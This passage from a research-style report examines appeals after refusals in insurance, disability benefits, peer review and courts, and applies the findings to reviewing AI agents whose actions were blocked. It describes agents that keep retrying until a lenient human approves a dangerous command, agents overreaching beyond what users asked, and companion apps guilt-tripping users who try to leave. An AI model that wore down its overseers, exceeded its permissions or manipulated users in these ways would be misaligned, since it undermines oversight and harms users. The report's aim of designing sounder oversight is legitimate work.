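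A judge's role can also affect its decision. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), AI models answered a question and then received a counterargument, either from a user who challenged their answer in the same conversation or as one of two positions to assess neutrally. All but one of the models sided with the counterargument more often when the user pressed it. DeepSeek-V3 did so 36.5% of the time when the user challenged it and 31.7% of the time when it assessed the two positions. The difference is modest, but it is a reason not to let an agent argue its appeal in the conversation where it received the refusal. A new judge that took no part in that conversation could read the original reasons and the appeal side by side.

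## Records from appeals and repeated requests in working institutions

Insurers, benefit agencies and courts deal every day with people who ask again after a refusal. Their records cover millions of decisions with real consequences and show who persisted and who then won. The records seldom show whether the later decision was right, because no one has a definitive answer to whether a patient needed an operation or a claimant was able to work. People who ask again may also have different cases from people who give up.

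### What a high reversal rate can mean

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's own Medicare health insurance, which mostly covers people aged 65 or over. The insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests (7.7%) at least in part. Patients and their doctors appealed against only 11.5% of the refusals, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

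Someone who persists in this system therefore usually wins. For every 1,000 refusals, there are 115 appeals and about 93 reversals, and at least three very different situations would produce those numbers:

| Situation | Wrong refusals among the 1,000 | Wrong refusals that still stand | Correct refusals that reviewers reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients appeal against every wrong refusal and few others, and reviewers are accurate | 93 | 0 | 0 |
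| Appealed cases are typical of all refusals, and reviewers are accurate | 807 | 714 | 0 |
| Every refusal was correct, but reviewers give way to most people who ask again | 0 | 0 | 93 |

When an appeal succeeds, the insurer may have been wrong to deny the original request, or the request may have lacked necessary documents, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Both probably happen. If an appeal supplied the missing documents, the reviewer was right to respond to the new information.

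Comparisons between groups help a little. If people appeal mainly when they have a strong case, success should be most common where appeals are rarest. The government's own scheme showed this pattern in 2022. People appealed 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while for ambulance transport they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. Among the private insurers, however, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51.0%). Centene, which refused an unusually large share of requests, reversed 95.5% of its appealed refusals. Insurers must also differ in how carefully they decide to refuse requests, how readily they reverse their decisions, or both.

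A direct test would be to give independent doctors a random sample of refusals, some appealed and some not, without telling them which were which. A company could do the same with the requests it blocks from AI agents. Unless it also checks the blocks that nobody contested, it can't tell whether a high reversal rate means its filter is too strict or its reviewers are too lenient.

### A disability claim at three levels

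Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a US benefit for people with little income who are disabled, blind or over 65. A state agency makes the initial medical decision on a disability claim. A claimant whom it refuses can ask for a *reconsideration* by a different examiner, and then for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The Social Security Administration's *SSI Annual Statistical Report, 2025* gives these figures for claims filed in 2021, nearly all of which now have a final decision:

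| Level | Decisions | Claims allowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial decision | 1,131,693 | 393,392 | 34.8% |
| Reconsideration | 319,830 | 48,188 | 15.1% |
| Hearing or above | 181,840 | 86,868 | 47.8% |

The agency initially refused 738,301 claims. About 43% of these went to reconsideration, and about two thirds of the claims refused there reached a hearing. Reconsideration and hearings added 135,056 approvals, which raised the share of claims allowed from 34.8% to 46.9%. About a quarter of all successful claims had therefore been refused at least once.

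About 418,000 claims ended at the first refusal, and the records don't show how many would have succeeded on appeal. If they were as strong as the claims that continued, 42% of which eventually succeeded, appealing them would have added about 177,000 allowances. It would have added almost none if people gave up because they knew their claims were weak.

The appeal records rule out the simplest model of retries, in which every attempt has the same chance of success. Reconsideration is mostly another look at the file, and it seldom changes the result. At a hearing, claimants can speak to the judge, often with a lawyer's help and new medical evidence, and their health may have worsened while they waited. Many of the judges who reach a different answer are therefore considering facts that the earlier reviewers didn't have.

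Success at a hearing also depends on which claims get that far. The agency initially allowed 51.6% of children's claims, and judges allowed 37.7% of those that reached them. For adults under 65, the figures were 30.6% and 48.2%. When the agency approves more of the strong claims at the start, fewer are left for the judges. But that can't be the full explanation, because children's claims also succeeded more often at reconsideration (22.9% compared with 14.3%).

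The share of claims that judges allow at hearings has changed too much over time to be a good measure of how often the first decision was wrong. Judges allowed 62.1% of the claims filed in 2006 that reached them, but only 41.7% of those filed in 2013, while the initial allowance rate fell by less than four percentage points. They also decided over 40% more cases from the later year, so either the cases had become weaker or the judges had become stricter. *Daily Dose of Data from SSA* (2025), published by NOSSCR, an organisation of claimants' representatives, reports that judges allowed 51% of claims in 2024, up from 45% in 2023, with little change at the earlier levels.

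### Whether the first speaker sways reviewers

Randomised trials of how judges influence one another are rare in working institutions, but academic peer review has produced one. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) ran it at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, and reported it in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*. ICML reviewers first submit written reviews with scores, then read the authors' reply and discuss the paper among themselves.

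The researchers chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and had divided their reviewers. For 755 of them, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later invited the least favourable one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Reviewers didn't always comply, but the most favourable one opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second.

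The conference accepted 21% of papers in the group with favourable openers, compared with 25% of the rest. If the opening speaker swayed the other reviewers, the first figure should have been higher. The difference could be due to chance (interval from 8 points lower to 1 point higher). Average scores hardly changed in either group, and the openers themselves shifted towards the other reviewers' views.

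This result is more reassuring than the model of growing stubbornness in juries, in which an early lead matters a great deal. One likely reason is that the reviewers, unlike most jurors, had committed to a written verdict before anyone spoke. But the trial varied who spoke first, not who spoke longest or kept repeating a point, and the average discussion had only about four messages.

The spread of reviewers' scores on each paper fell by about a fifth in both groups, but closer agreement doesn't mean the reviewers were more accurate. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 2000 study of medical reviewers by Hofer and others, in which discussion increased agreement within each pair of reviewers but not between different pairs.

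### Scores after an author's rebuttal

A conference that lets authors answer their reviewers is letting them press for a better verdict after a poor one. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, and Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, saved the scores from before and after the rebuttals. In 2025, reviewers raised 23% of scores and lowered about 1%. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports 30% and 1.5% for papers that reached a decision rather than being withdrawn.

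Scores would mostly rise even if every correction were justified, because authors point out the mistakes that hurt them and have no reason to mention the ones that helped, and nobody has the job of arguing for a lower score. The one-sided movement therefore doesn't prove that reviewers give in.

The content of a reply seems to matter. Kargaran and colleagues found that replies with evidence were associated with higher scores, and vague defences with unchanged ones. But these links are weak, and bare statements of agreement or disagreement were also associated with higher scores. The best predictors were the reviewer's own initial score and the other reviewers' scores. Many reviewers raised their scores within an hour of the reviews' release, when authors had barely had time to respond, so some of the change must come from seeing what other reviewers thought.

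Arbuzov and colleagues report that in 2025, reviewers who had scored a paper more than 2.5 points below the other reviewers raised their scores half the time, while those at least that far above lowered theirs only one time in twenty. About three in ten papers had one outlying low review. When that reviewer raised the score, the conference accepted 53% of the papers, compared with 19% when the reviewer did not.

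To find out what this pattern would do by itself, the researchers simulated it:

1. They fitted a model to the first-round scores, in which a paper's quality is whatever its reviewers' judgments have in common.
2. For each simulated review, they drew a final score from real reviews that had started with the same score and stood at a similar distance from the other reviewers.
3. They accepted the top 32% of papers by average score, before and after these changes.

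The simulated changes followed the real pattern but carried no new information about the papers. For 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper still rose from 0.15 to 0.26, compared with 0.33 in the real data. But the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%, because a lone low score tends to rise whether or not it was right.

Real rebuttals do contain information, so the simulation shows only that agreement can grow while accuracy falls. An experiment at NeurIPS 2021 better reflects what happens in practice. Two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers, and their average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. If discussion had mainly helped reviewers find the right answer, the correlation should have risen more.

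### When AI makes persistence cheap

Preparing a lawsuit without a lawyer used to take a lot of work, which limited how many people tried. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). The share with a self-represented party had long been about 11% but reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* finds nearly the same increase in a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings. The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* puts the 2025 total at 41,490 cases, almost double the average before AI tools became common.

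Each case also seems to create more work. *Pro Se Automation*, another account of Shah and Levy's research, reports that the total number of court-record entries made in the first 180 days of self-represented cases rose by 158%. Since the number of cases didn't quite double, entries per case must have risen by roughly 30% or more. Some of those entries are judges' orders and opponents' replies, so the count is a better measure of the burden on the court than of one party's persistence.

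The evidence that AI is responsible for the rise in self-represented cases is good but incomplete. In a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the share that tested positive for AI-generated text rose from almost nothing to more than 18% in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in over a third of 2026 civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. Self-represented proceedings in Australia's Federal Court rose from 477 to 861 in a year, but EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures don't link the increase to AI.

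Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that AI has led to more filings by people without lawyers, but not to more success in court. This is mildly reassuring, though win rates have the same weakness as reversal rates. If AI brings in weaker cases, an unchanged win rate could mean that judges have become easier to persuade.

Courts have mostly responded case by case. Hill (2026) reports in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* that in November 2026 a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing for himself in his own case, after he allegedly swamped the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated. Lawyers don't always show restraint either. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* that two months earlier, three Florida judges rebuked a family lawyer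 for AI-generated "frivolous, scattershot arguments". Mach (2026) reports in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* that a British Columbia appeal judge warned in October that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings, and said AI had created problems of access to justice.

Too many requests can make verdicts worse without persuading anyone, because each case gets less attention. ICLR 2027 had 40,458 papers under review, more than twice as many as the year before. Arbuzov and colleagues stress that their data can't show whether AI tools caused the increase. The conference limited each author to 20 submissions, but by early November papers still had only about three reviews each, down from about four. Reviewers also scored papers on a scale with four levels instead of six. In the researchers' model, the share of accepted papers that deserved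 their place fell from 63.9% to 58.5%. Fewer reviews and the coarser scale accounted for 4.7 points of that 5.4-point drop.

### Approving one request after another

People who supervise AI agents also face many requests, since a coding agent may ask permission before each command it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show how carefully users read the prompts.

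Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The results favour a product that Anthropic was promoting. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at random times, so the apparent decline could have another cause. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the command, so fatigue can't be the main reason they did.

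The prompts themselves may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action, while others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

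People who set rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% among people who judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The two designs differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why people who saw fewer prompts approved more overreaching actions.

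Yan's participants were still much better at refusing than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described actions in plain language, and more than a third of those actions were improper. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and people who rarely see a bad request may stop looking for one.

These studies measure what happens when an agent makes many requests, but not when it tries again after a refusal. Anthropic's tool goes back to asking the user if its automated check blocks an agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session. A persistent agent therefore moves from a check that caught 89% of dangerous commands to people who caught 14%. Users might be more alert after a run of blocks, especially if they can see what the agent tried, but the experiment didn't test this. Ending the task would be a safer default where a mistake could do serious damage.

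### Pressing people who say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, provide a clearer case of insistence. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in chats on six popular apps and end each one by saying goodbye. The app's character answered 37% of 1,200 farewells with an emotional appeal, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that it had more to share.

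In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The replies also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

A reviewer can keep arguing without changing the verdict, and has less of a personal tie to an agent, but each reply, even an irritated one, gives the agent another hearing. This is another reason to hear an appeal outside the conversation where the agent was refused.

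### Rules against arguing again

Institutions that handle appeals have developed rules to limit repeated argument. Each one can also hurt someone with a good case:

| Rule | What it stops | Whom it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on length | Padding and long lists of claims | Someone whose sound case is complicated |
| Limit on attempts | Repeated tries at a fallible reviewer | Someone whom every reviewer so far has wrongly refused |
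| New evidence required | Restating the same case | Someone whose original evidence was enough but whose reviewer misread it |
| Finality | Reopening a settled case | Someone whose proof turns up late |
| Fresh reviewer | Wearing down one person | Someone whose first reviewer had come to understand a difficult case |
| Exclusion of cumulative evidence | Repeats, and allies who add nothing | Someone whose extra witness really is independent |

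Limits on length have the most experimental support. Padding conference reviews raised their scores, and word limits reduced an AI advocate's persuasiveness and kept an AI critic from overwhelming its judge. But those experiments measured persuasion, ratings or training results, not whether a length limit makes verdicts on appeals more accurate.

From October 1999, ten US states dropped the reconsideration step for new disability claims, removing one chance to appeal, and all ten had restored it by 2020. The national tables combine these states with the rest, so they can't show whether fewer deserving claimants succeeded as a result. Comparing the ten states with the others before and after each change would be more informative.

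In 2011, the agency also stopped letting people file a new application while an earlier one was under review, according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026). Yearly applications fell from 2.8 million to 2.2 million by 2014, but the economy was recovering from a recession at the same time. The rule is less strict than a cap because it blocks parallel requests without ending the appeal. A company could apply it to AI agents by allowing only one open request for each change.

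A rule that requires new evidence needs an exception for reviewers' mistakes. American courts commonly reconsider a ruling if a party identifies new evidence or a clear error, which protects people whose evidence the court misread. Scores at ICLR rose after evidence-backed replies, which is consistent with this approach but isn't a test of it. Requiring new evidence can also tempt people to hold some back for a later round. The disability agency now sets deadlines for submitting evidence before a hearing, which discourages this but can hurt a claimant whose doctor is slow to send records. With AI advocates, someone must also check that the new evidence is real, since a model can easily invent statistics.

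The records are least informative about finality, because nobody learns how a closed case would have ended. The harm done by a final refusal depends on what the refused person can do next. A company could make a block final for one version of a software change but let the AI agent submit a new version that fixes the problem. The company would need to check that the new version differs in substance, or the agent could get another review by changing a few words.

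Disability reconsiderations and Medicare Advantage appeals both go to someone who did not make the original decision. Reviewers reversed 15% of refusals in the disability system and 81% in Medicare Advantage, so having a new reviewer does little by itself to explain how often refusals are reversed. The new reviewer also needs a record of earlier refusals, because without one an appeal is just another independent try.

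Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses repetition most directly. It lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by dangers such as wasting time or needlessly presenting cumulative evidence. In a jury trial, the judge can remove the repeats before the jurors hear them. A judge sitting without a jury must look at the evidence to exclude it, and by then the repeated claim may already seem more familiar.

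Institutions that oversee AI could copy the arrangement used in jury trials by having a clerk or a separate model merge repeated points before the reviewer sees the file. The mock-trial experiment on repeated phrases was too small to show how much this would protect a verdict. A better test would use appeals with known right answers and give half the reviewers the full file and half the merged one. Merging would be worth adopting if reviewers with the merged file approved fewer bad requests without refusing more good ones.
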